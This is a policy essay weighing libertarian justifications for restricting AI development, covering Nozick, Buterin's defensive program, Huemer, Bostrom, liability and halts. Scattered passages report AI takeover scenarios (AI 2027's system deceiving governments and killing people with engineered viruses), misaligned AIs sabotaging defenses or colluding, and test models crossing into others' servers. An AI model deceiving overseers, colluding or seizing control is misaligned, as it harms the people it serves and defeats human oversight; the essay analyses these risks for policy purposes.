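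Restrictions against misuse can create much stronger claims to compensation because they affect ordinary users. Suppose officials bar a chemist from using AI because they think he is unusually likely to make a weapon, while all his competitors use it. He is in the same position as Nozick's epileptic, who is forbidden to drive, and the public would owe him enough to make up for the handicap. He can also object that the state may not restrain him at all, because he has not decided to do anything wrong. Nozick asked in a footnote whether full compensation would make such a restraint permissible, but he did not answer.

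Nozick expected that having to compensate the people it restricts would discourage the public from imposing needless restrictions. If a ban would benefit the public less than it would harm those people, the public would not be willing to pay for it. This check hardly works for AI companies, because the public would owe most of them nothing. The public could halt them out of an exaggerated fear and lose only the products they would have made.

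Nozick also considered paying people to accept a restraint instead of forcing it on them. He saw that this would usually give them too much bargaining power, since only the dangerous person can sell his own restraint. But if the public only needs to bring the total danger below some level, it need not restrain everyone, so people have to compete on price. With the 1,000 developers whose combined risk was about 1%, a state that could tolerate 100 of them might pay the 900 that asked for the least to accept the restraint. Officials would not have to judge whose products were most valuable.

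Such payments might attract companies that wanted only to collect them, but under Nozick's theory of exchange the state would owe those companies nothing. Nozick imagines a man who plans an ugly building only so that his neighbor will pay him not to build it. The neighbor ends up no better off than if the man had never existed, and Nozick compares the deal to blackmail. In his view, a blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, not counting the payment itself. A company that never wanted to train a model would likewise give up nothing by agreeing not to. The state would have to find out which companies really meant to train one, and every company would have a reason to say that it did.

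## Would defensive measures alone be enough?

A country that may not attack a neighbor for growing stronger may still build a wall, because the wall takes nothing the neighbor had a right to. Defensive measures against AI have the same advantage. A government that pays for vaccines or safer software forbids nobody to train a model, so it owes no company compensation. It also doesn't have to decide how large a risk must be before it violates rights, or whether a training run is more like a roulette wheel or an army.

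Armies already run radar stations and patrols without first proving that any particular country plans to invade. Defensive measures also protect people from attackers the law cannot reach, such as a foreign government or an anonymous person who has downloaded a model's weights. Misjudging the threat also does less harm with defensive measures than with bans. Clean air in schools and offices would prevent a lot of flu even if AI never caused an epidemic, whereas banning a harmless technology would bring no benefit.

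Libertarians can leave some defensive measures to the market, because a bank has good reason to secure its own computers. But an office owner who filters the air also protects people the workers would have infected at home, and those people pay him nothing. A minarchist who accepts taxes for an army can accept taxes for air filtering for the same reason, although anyone who shares Volokh's view of asteroids would first ask whether a person had caused the disease.

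Some measures that people call defensive do restrict others. Quarantines and compulsory vaccination use force against people who have attacked nobody. A government that released a self-spreading software patch would enter computers without their owners' consent. The case for stopping at defense applies only to measures that people are free to refuse, apart from the tax that funds them.

### Buterin's program

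Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a program of this kind in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and "d" stands for several words, including defense, decentralization and democracy. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack and discourage those that do the opposite.

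He argues that freedom depends on defense being easy. Switzerland could leave most power to its provinces partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects fighting until the strongest party rules. Good defenses also reduce the excuses for coercion, since a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to go after people who spread a disease. He tells libertarians that d/acc is a version of their view, though one that accepts some government intervention now to prevent "much worse un-freedom tomorrow".

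Buterin does not expect the profit motive alone to lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. But he distrusts central planning, so he has promoted quadratic funding, in which a matching fund tops up private donations, giving more to projects with many supporters. If 100 people give $1 each, the standard formula awards the project $10,000, while one person's gift of $100 earns no match. He admits that such schemes turn into popularity contests, and that a neutral one would fund both sides of a war. Someone also has to pay into the matching fund, which has its own free-rider problem.

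AI safety researchers objected that defenses take decades to build and that superintelligence might be only six years away. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, conceded that he had offered no way to slow dangerous technology down. He proposed starting with legal liability for damage done with AI, which would fall on users, developers and the companies that offer AI as a service. He also suggested holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give everyone a strong motive to secure their computers, but it would also make the victim of a break-in pay for what the intruder did. A libertarian court could accept this only if leaving a computer unprotected were reckless.

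If Vitalik Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. In December 2025 he again preferred this emergency power to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on building large data centers, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

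Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, better methods would make up for even a 99% cut in computing power in about 31 months, or somewhat longer if research slowed during the pause.

### Filters, patches and loyal assistants

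Developers can defend against cyberattacks by using AI to search their code for flaws before release, proving mathematically that a program meets its specification (formal verification), and running programs in isolation so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the rest. Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defenders will eventually have the advantage because developers can search their code before attackers can. He expects bugs to remain where people cannot state clearly what they want, and in software that doesn't need to be secure. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per 1,000 lines of code, from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. This is thin support for a forecast, and the trend depends on the best security techniques, which many hospitals and power companies do not use.

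**Engineered disease.** Buildings can filter their air or disinfect it with ultraviolet light, and laboratories can test sewage for new viruses. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that to 1 or fewer, and the outbreak would stop growing.

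That calculation assumes everybody takes part. If only half of all infections happen in buildings with clean air, better air cuts the total by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the combined factor falls to about 7. Measles would still spread, but the original strain of Covid, which each infected person passed to two or three others, would not. So partial adoption can work well against ordinary viruses and still fail against the worst ones. An attacker with a capable AI would presumably choose one of the worst, or one that does not travel through the air.

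Buterin says a runaway AI could take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. The first two call for the defenses above. To counter persuasion, he wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and warns them of manipulation. He also recommends ways to get food, power and communications without long supply chains, so that people could survive if large systems failed. A government could also prepare to cut the power to a data center quickly.

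### What would people pay?

Richard Posner, a US federal judge, estimated what Americans would pay for protection from asteroids. According to Ronald Bailey's *Earth Killers From Outer Space* in Reason, Posner assumed that the average American would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The yearly risk of dying in an asteroid strike that threatens civilization is about 1 in 2 million, which is 20 times smaller, so protection from it is worth $3.50 a year per person. For 280 million Americans, that comes to about $1 billion a year. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on finding and tracking asteroids.

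If an AI disaster had a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing each American, the same method would justify spending about $20 billion a year against it. At 1 in 1,000, it would justify about $2 trillion, roughly twice the US military budget. Expert estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of 100, so the method cannot determine the right budget, but it does show that even a small risk would justify a large one.

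Posner's figure gives the value of removing the whole risk. If $20 billion of filters and software removed only a tenth of the risk, they would be worth $2 billion. The figure also includes only what Americans would pay for their own safety, leaving out the value of protecting their children, future generations and everyone abroad. And the average includes people who would pay nothing but whom a tax would charge anyway.

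Bailey supports planetary defense against asteroids as a public good but expects any agency in charge of it to exaggerate the danger to get more money. He also reports a warning from the former astronaut Russell Schweickart. As a spacecraft pushes an asteroid off course, the point where it would land moves across other countries, so China might ask why it should risk being hit by an asteroid that was headed for Europe. Protecting one group can therefore endanger another, as when a vaccine laboratory keeps dangerous viruses next to somebody's home.

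### Huemer's missing option

The philosopher Michael Huemer, an anarcho-capitalist, had long thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. In July 2020 he published one he could not answer, in *The Case for Tyranny*. He says he chose the title to attract readers, and that the argument supports "a pretty intrusive state", not concentration camps or censorship.

He begins by estimating how many lives would be lost to extinction. If humanity lasted another million years with 8 billion people living 80 years each, 100 trillion people would live. A decision with a one in a million chance of ending the species would then lose 100 million lives on average. Someone who believes that only living people have rights can reject this step, but the rest of the argument still applies, because destroying the species would also kill everyone alive.

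Huemer then says that free societies have more crime, which they could tolerate while a single criminal could kill at most a few thousand people. He expects this to change because technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use while remaining as easy to abuse as ever. Terrorists, for example, have flown passenger jets into buildings. In his example of a future technology, a device that lets anybody design a cuter kitten would also let them design a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. He expects that if these trends continue, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and that somebody among 8 billion people will want to.

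He considers what a society could do:

- It could restrict only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked for nuclear weapons, but there may soon be too many such technologies, and nobody can foresee them all.
- It could build defenses. These have the same problem, and attack is usually cheaper. When the Soviet Union considered missile defense, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would simply build more missiles, which cost less than the means to shoot them down.
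- It could monitor everyone at all times, government officials above all, so that others could step in when somebody began to destroy the world.

The fourth option is blank, and Huemer asks his readers to fill it in.

If his argument is right, any solution would have to stop almost every attempt to end the world. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a one in a billion chance of trying in a given year. On average eight people would try each year, and at least one almost certainly would. If defenses defeated 99% of the attempts, the chance of disaster would still be about 8% a year, or 55% over ten years. Monitoring that missed one plotter in 100 would leave the same risk, so the problem applies to his third option as much as his second.

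His missile example also doesn't fit every defense. An interceptor can stop only one missile, so an attacker wins by building more, but an air filter keeps working however many viruses somebody releases. An attacker who wants to kill everyone also has to succeed everywhere, including on remote islands, so defenses that could not prevent a terrible epidemic might still prevent extinction.

### Replies from the comments

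Several readers answered that the state is the greater danger, since governments have done most of history's mass killing. Huemer agreed that governments create existential risks but thought that individuals would create more. He was nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year if anybody could destroy it, but thought it would last far longer if only the largest governments could, because almost everyone wants to live and a large group is unlikely to choose suicide.

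One reader proposed monitoring dangerous machines instead of people. Huemer replied that somebody would disable the security software or disconnect the dangerous part. Another reader wanted to hold sellers liable for what their customers do, and expected that gun dealers would then set up excellent background checks overnight. Others hoped for better moral education, which Huemer thought could make murderers rare but not rare enough. He agreed that space colonies would help, but said people are much closer to being able to destroy a planet than to settling another one.

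A reader named Brian pointed out that Huemer's book says armies would shrink in a society without a state because defense takes fewer resources than attack, whereas here he says the reverse. Huemer did not reply, but the two claims may be compatible. A conqueror needs the land and its people in working order and has to hold them against resistance, while someone who only wants to destroy them does not. Defense could therefore take few resources against an invading army but many against a murderer with a virus. Brian also doubted that a technology would go from harmless to world-ending overnight. He thought people should expect smaller disasters first and could wait for that evidence.

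A follower of Nozick would see compulsory monitoring as preventive restraint of billions of people who have not decided to do wrong, which Nozick's principle about later wrongdoing forbids. Compensating them would accomplish little, because the people who lost privacy would also be the ones who gained safety and owed the payments.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument a year before Huemer, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which the police cannot reliably stop small groups, no authority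 can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over a decade.

His best-known example is "easy nukes". Physicists might have discovered that anyone could make a nuclear explosion from ordinary materials, and it was luck that they did not. Bostrom thinks a civilization would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance to survive such a discovery. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that sends video and sound to computers that scan for suspicious behavior.

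He holds that because the hypothesis may be true, people have some reason to want such powers, but they must weigh that reason against the dangers of tyranny. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that people should build this system.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He also cites the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of such a trend would be some comfort, but it would not rule out what Bostrom fears, a single discovery that changes everything at once.

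Another reply is that faster progress could make people safer. Suppose the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote, such as a deadly virus and its vaccine. If people draw one ball at a time, there is an even chance that the virus comes first. If they draw both at once, the vaccine always arrives with the virus. Where every danger has an antidote, a free society in which many people invent at the same time would be safer than a cautious one. However, an attacker has to release the virus only once, while defenders have to make and deliver billions of doses, so the virus could spread before enough people are vaccinated even if both were discovered on the same day.

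The replies about power are stronger. A world government that watched everyone would need AI to read the recordings and weapons to put down rebellions, so it would hold the technologies it was supposed to control. It would have a motive to suppress any invention that threatened its position, including antidotes. It also might not use its powers against the dangers that justified them, just as governments often keep subsidizing pollution when they could easily stop. Buterin similarly warns that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and notes that any government's AI safety rules are likely to exempt its own military.

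For a minarchist, these replies weaken the case for monitoring everyone but don't strengthen the case for relying on defense. Huemer's option could be worse than the danger, and the defenses could still fail.

### Who is gaining, attackers or defenders?

Huemer assumed that attack is cheaper than defense, and recent computer security incidents partly support him. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker behind it.

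Defenders have gained as well. In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and discovered 18 real ones that nobody had known about. Attackers can use the same skill, so the advantage goes to whoever uses it first. A company can find and fix flaws in its code before release, but a hospital that takes months to install a repair can be attacked in the meantime.

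In biology, the worrying evidence is about access to expert knowledge. In a 2025 test of practical laboratory problems in virology, OpenAI's model o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. This suggests that expert advice is no longer scarce, though it does not show that a beginner could make a weapon, because answering questions is easier than growing a virus.

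Later that year, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The defenders responded well, but only because the researchers warned them before an attacker exploited the flaw. By Huemer's logic, the roughly 3% that the software still missed matters a great deal.

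Neither attackers nor defenders have a settled advantage in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The two fields differ mostly in how quickly defenders can act, since developers can repair software in days, while replacing the ventilation in millions of buildings takes years.

### When the strongest AI is the attacker

A runaway system would be a harder opponent than any criminal. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes one. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of governments, secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen viruses, triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

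Buterin replied that the scenario gives one side extraordinary powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. Constant monitoring for new genetic sequences would make an epidemic hard to hide. Even imperfect defenses could deter an AI that already held a strong position, because it might not risk an attack that could partly fail. His argument depends on local authorities controlling their own security, the AI being unable to hack every defense at once, and people still wanting to defend themselves.

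Kokotajlo (2025), AI 2027's lead author, answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that there may be no friendly AI to build the defenses. If every superintelligence has aims its makers did not intend, the attackers would be building the filters, sensors and personal assistants. They could run impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop them. He adds that a six-month lead might be decisive. He prefers protecting possible victims to hunting attackers where there is a choice, but often there is none. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can live in body armor. A minimal state's police work the same way, so a libertarian who accepts them already accepts that defense, in the narrow sense of protecting victims, is not always enough.

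Tom Davidson thought six months was too short for an AI to take over, since physical equipment takes years to install. He also suggested that developers could catch a dishonest system by asking both it and human experts for the 50 best defensive projects, then checking whether it had left out good ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what counted as a suspicious omission. Lukas Finnveden warned that several hostile systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace, nobody had built one to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

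The disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the leading system is. Buterin writes that defense is unrealistic exactly when one party gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants advanced AI to spread widely, including through published weights, so that every system has rivals. But wide access also gives more people the means to make a weapon, so a policy that helps against a runaway system can weaken the defense against misuse. In 2023 he was more pessimistic. He feared that the strongest AI would improve itself and pull ahead, and wrote that no group of people using hand-operated tools could hold out against a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. He proposed connecting human brains directly to computers, which would take far longer than defensive measures such as installing air filters.

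Buterin, the best-known advocate of defense, also favors slowing down superintelligent AI, because he thinks ten years of preparation are safer than three. For his emergency cut in computing power to work, manufacturers would have to build the signature requirement into their chips while every AI system was still under control, so the rule would bind companies that had not yet endangered anyone.

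## Which restrictions on AI development could a defense rationale justify?

To justify a restriction like Buterin's emergency cut in computing power as defense, a minarchist has to show that it meets four conditions:

1. It answers a violation of rights, meaning that the people it restrains are imposing a danger that they have no right to impose.
2. The danger would exist even if nobody made a further decision to do wrong.
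3. No less intrusive measure would work.
4. The state compensates the people it restrains, if it owes them compensation.

The conditions about later wrongdoing and compensation come from Nozick. The intrusiveness condition follows from the idea of defense, since a man who shoots a trespasser he could have turned away uses more force than defense requires.

The table applies these conditions to seven measures, starting with the least intrusive. It assumes that the aim is to prevent loss of control.

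| Measure | Does it answer a rights violation? | Does the danger need no further wrong? | Does nothing milder work? | Does the state owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes, if the system might escape | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private auditing | Yes, if the system might escape | Yes | If companies' own reports are unreliable | No |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | If the company could not pay for the harm | No |
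| Licenses | Yes, if the risk is high enough | Yes, for training and testing | If audits and liability fail | Rarely |
| Chip controls | Not for most chip owners | Not for most chip owners | If the state cannot find the developers directly | Yes, to harmless owners |
| Cap or halt | Yes, if the risk is high enough | Yes | If nobody can show that a system is safe | Rarely to developers, more often to others |
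| State takeover | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No measure aimed at preventing misuse meets the condition about further wrongdoing, because a criminal still has to decide to commit the crime. A libertarian can still support a ban on companies helping customers they know to be criminals.

### Publishing the evidence

California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026). On Nozick's view, a company whose system might escape would already owe the public its safety evidence, so a law requiring publication would enforce an existing duty. The case for required disclosure is weaker when the danger is misuse by others, because the company has not decided to do anything wrong. Nozick counted an order to report to an official every week as preventive restraint, and a company that has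 to report on what criminals might do with its product is in a similar position, though the burden is small.

Some free-market writers who reject heavier rules accept this one. Koonin, in a Hoover Institution working paper, would shape AI development instead of preventing it, and wants frontier developers to operate with some transparency and accountability. Thierer would go less far, and defends "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The economist John Cochrane also prefers competition and the rule of law to preemptive regulation, according to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

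Winter and Bullock reply that this position usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. They point out that almost nobody would let private individuals buy as many nuclear weapons as they liked. Watner would, but most libertarians would not.

Their own proposal is to avoid strict rules for now and to train officials, gather information and pass flexible laws, so that governments can act competently if the danger becomes clear. They would let governments spend almost unlimited money on this, since the burden would fall on taxpayers and hardly on AI companies. For a minarchist, however, the taxes also need a justification, and an agency with trained staff and unused powers will have reasons to use those powers.

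Disclosure alone also doesn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model. A developer could publish an estimate that its next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone and then train it.

### Private auditors between the state and the companies

Ball was the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He wants private institutions to stand between the state and the AI companies, so that officials who seek power would not deal with the companies directly.

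In a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball described a system in which the government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that chose to apply. A certificate would protect a company from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Officials would supervise the certifiers, and the certifiers would oversee the companies.

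Because the scheme is voluntary, it hardly needs a defense rationale. The protection from lawsuits is harder to justify. If a crime's victims have a valid claim against a developer that carelessly helped the criminal, the state would be giving away their claim. If they have no such claim, because only the criminal wronged them, a just legal system would already protect the developer, and the certificate would add little protection. The scheme works best where courts hold companies liable too often, as Ball thinks American courts are starting to do.

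A developer that chooses its own certifier might also look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could withdraw its authorization from careless certifiers, but that would make certifiers dependent on the state, whose involvement they are supposed to limit.

Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, cites the 1975 Asilomar conference in California as an example of self-regulation without any government role. Biologists there agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines the following year, and laboratories had to follow them to keep NIH funding.

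Ball describes his goal as "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *A simple model of AI governance* (2026). Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration, but he expects that a government with no say would "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants interference that makes AI somewhat safer and gives officials some control, and the feeling of control, without giving them too much.

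Cowen would restrain a company partly because the state would otherwise do something worse to it, so his argument is not really about defense. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper should pay a gang a modest sum so that it does not burn down the shop. Paying may be prudent, but it does not give the gang a right to the money. Ball's argument from national defense could give the state a right to interfere, but only where interference protects people, not where it merely reassures officials.

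### An $800 billion company and a $5 trillion disaster

Many libertarians prefer liability to regulation because liability forbids nothing in advance and makes people pay only for harm they have done. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that liability cannot deal with the largest disasters. In his example, somebody uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it and still leave most of the damage unpaid.

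This also weakens the company's reasons to prevent the attack. If the chance of it is 1%, the expected damage is $50 billion. The owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $8 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the danger would therefore be worth buying for the public but not for the owners. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth more than $1.5 trillion, still less than a third of the damage.

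Ball's example is a case of misuse, so a follower of Nozick could say that the attacker, not the company, owes the $5 trillion. The same arithmetic applies to loss of control, where the company's responsibility is much clearer.

Compulsory insurance would help up to a point. An insurer that could lose billions has a reason to inspect the company and to charge it more if it is careless. But no insurer could pay $5 trillion either, so the policy would need a limit, and above it the owners would again have too little to lose. The United States has had this problem with nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what operators owe for an accident. Operators buy private insurance and, after an accident, contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. Libertarian critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears the rest of the risk.

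Robin Hanson has proposed raising the damages for small accidents that look like the beginning of a large one. Courts would multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each warning sign, such as a system that deceived people, fought its owners for control or stole property. With a factor of 2 and three warning signs, the owner would owe $80 million for $10 million of harm. A company can afford to pay for a near miss, so it would have a reason to avoid one. But the scheme depends on small accidents happening before a large one. It would also trouble libertarians who want punishment to stay close to the harm, such as Rothbard, who thought a thief should lose about twice what he stole.

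Soares wanted companies to pay for the risk of extinction in advance because nobody could sue them afterward. For disasters of that size, it is easier to show that no milder measure would work, and the state has a better case for acting before anyone is hurt.

### Permission to train or release a model

Requiring a license to train a model is easier to justify as defense than requiring a license to release one. A company that needs permission to release a model usually has to satisfy officials about what its customers might do, even though those customers have not yet decided to do anything wrong. A training license can address the risk that a system escapes on its own.

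The case for licensing depends heavily on what companies must prove. Winter and Bullock consider and reject a version modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, under which companies could develop only systems already shown to be safe. They argue that every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so strictly requiring proof of safety would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. If no company could get a license, the requirement would in effect halt development, and the state would have to justify it as a halt.

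A more modest license could require precautions that an inspector can check. For example, a company might have to show that it can shut down a running system and that its test machines cannot reach other people's computers. Such a rule would have applied to a real boundary crossing, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's servers during a test, and it would not have forbidden any research.

Winter and Bullock also warn that excessive caution can do harm. They write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved, and they partly blame regulation for making nuclear power expensive. A theory of rights gives this harm more weight than lost profits or inventions, because people who burn coal put smoke into other people's lungs. A rule that keeps coal plants running therefore also prolongs a boundary crossing. A libertarian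 would have to ask whether a limit on AI does something similar, for example by delaying cleaner energy.

Early rules can also miss their target. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Ball defends waiting on principle, telling Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Waiting is sensible for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but if the first clear evidence of danger might be extinction itself, a government that only reacts cannot protect anybody.

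Few libertarians defend licensing. Thierer's permissionless innovation is its opposite, and Ball made his certificates optional. The student essay from the Mises Institute comes closest to supporting licensing, since it would permit dangerous technologies only with safeguards that others can verify. Libertarians also suspect that large companies welcome licenses because small competitors cannot afford the lawyers. That suspicion is a stronger objection to long, vague requirements than to a short list of physical precautions.

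### Controls on chips

Chip controls affect people who will never train a frontier model. Block and Block thought it absurd to forbid people to stockpile copper and zinc because a bomb contains them, and somebody who buys advanced chips to forecast the weather could make the same objection. He endangers nobody, so it is hard to defend stopping him as a response to a rights violation. He would also have a good claim to compensation if his competitors could still buy the chips.

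A register of large data centers would be much milder. It would show officials the few places where a frontier training run could happen and would not affect anyone else. Buterin's weekly signatures would be more intrusive because outsiders could switch off a machine whose owner had done nothing wrong, though he proposes using that power only in an emergency.

Export controls usually aim instead to keep a rival country from growing stronger. Nozick denied that a country may attack a neighbor for that reason. An export ban does not attack the rival, but it uses force against the state's own citizens who want to sell their property to a willing buyer. A minarchist could support a ban on selling weapons to a government that has decided to attack, but would find it harder to support a ban on sales to every company in a country because its government might attack one day.

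According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US government extended its export controls on November 19, 2026, to require a license for advanced chips that a data center uses to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been able to use chips abroad that they could not import. The rule depends on who the customer is, so it would not prevent a dangerous training run by an American company. It may be a reasonable precaution against a hostile state, but it is not a defense against loss of control in general.

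### The libertarian case for a halt

Soares and Yudkowsky lean libertarian on most other subjects, but they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. They think nobody knows how to control a machine far more intelligent than people, and that anyone who builds one with current methods will probably kill everybody. If they are right, a halt would meet all four conditions. The builder would violate everyone's rights, and the disaster could happen without anyone else doing wrong. Auditors cannot certify a safety method that does not exist, and nobody could collect damages after an extinction. The state would owe the companies little or no compensation.

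The argument therefore depends mainly on the probability of disaster. At a risk of 1 in a million, a state could rely on audits or charge companies for the danger, and a halt would be disproportionate. Soares and Yudkowsky think the risk is closer to certainty. Even a risk of 5% or 10% would be a far greater danger than courts normally allow, and a libertarian who accepted that estimate would need a specific reason to think that something milder than a halt could reduce it.

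Haldar objects that a halt would require "an all-seeing police state". Governments would have to look inside every data center and make chip manufacturers build processors that report forbidden work. Because people could also train AI on ordinary processors, he argues, officials would have to monitor all computing and ban encryption. They would also have to watch chip factories and monitor the electricity supply for signs of secret ones. He expects the agency enforcing the halt to move on to other technologies it considers dangerous.

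The strength of this objection depends on how long the halt lasts. Frontier training now takes large data centers, which are few and hard to hide, so governments could stop it for a year without entering anyone's home. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. A machine with eight of those chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the limit would affect hardly any private individuals at first. But if better methods cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of six each year, a limit with the same effect would fall from eight chips to one in about 14 months. Inspectors would soon have to watch small businesses, and later home computers.

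The two authors recognize this problem and would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods. That would slow the fall in the limit, but it would punish people for sharing ideas. A scientist who publishes a better algorithm endangers others only if somebody uses it to build a dangerous system, so a ban on publishing fails the condition about further wrongdoing. A short pause is therefore much easier to justify to libertarians than a permanent halt, though it makes sense only if researchers could use the time to learn how to control these systems.

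Haldar also attacks the philosophy behind the halt. He writes that some of the halt's supporters count the 10^58 minds that might exist in the future, which makes any suffering today look insignificant. This objection does not affect the libertarian argument, which relies only on the rights of people now alive. Nozick's side constraints would also forbid most of the sacrifices that worry Haldar.

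One commenter on Cochrane's views, who shares his distrust of regulators, favors an international pause because it demands less technical competence of officials.

Some of the people a pause would restrain have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. About 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a statement making that request, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Their signatures show that concern is common inside the industry, but the signers can consent only for themselves. Libertarians could first let the companies bind one another by contract. A joint promise to stop at a certain level might currently break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Repealing that obstacle would restrain nobody, but the contract would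 not bind a company that refused to sign or a government with its own program.

### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, considers a state takeover of AI development necessary and inevitable. According to Winter and Bullock's account of his essays, he expects the US government to ban private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own "AGI Manhattan Project", perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028.

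Libertarians have no reason to see a government takeover of AI development as defense. A government has only the rights that individuals can delegate to it, so a training run that is too dangerous for a company is also too dangerous for a government. The state therefore has no ground for stopping a company from doing a run that would be safe enough for the government to do. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that the army would guard the system better against foreign spies. But the state could require companies to improve their security, or help them do it, without taking over their work.

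Ball calls a state monopoly on AI "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" because it would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and cut everyone else off from the scientific and economic benefits. He also told Wiblin that he worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion. A libertarian who wants to prevent both kinds of concentration has a reason to keep several companies in business, but each of them adds to the risk of an accident.

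### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Ball wrote his warning after a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Later that year it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

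On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. On February 27, President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

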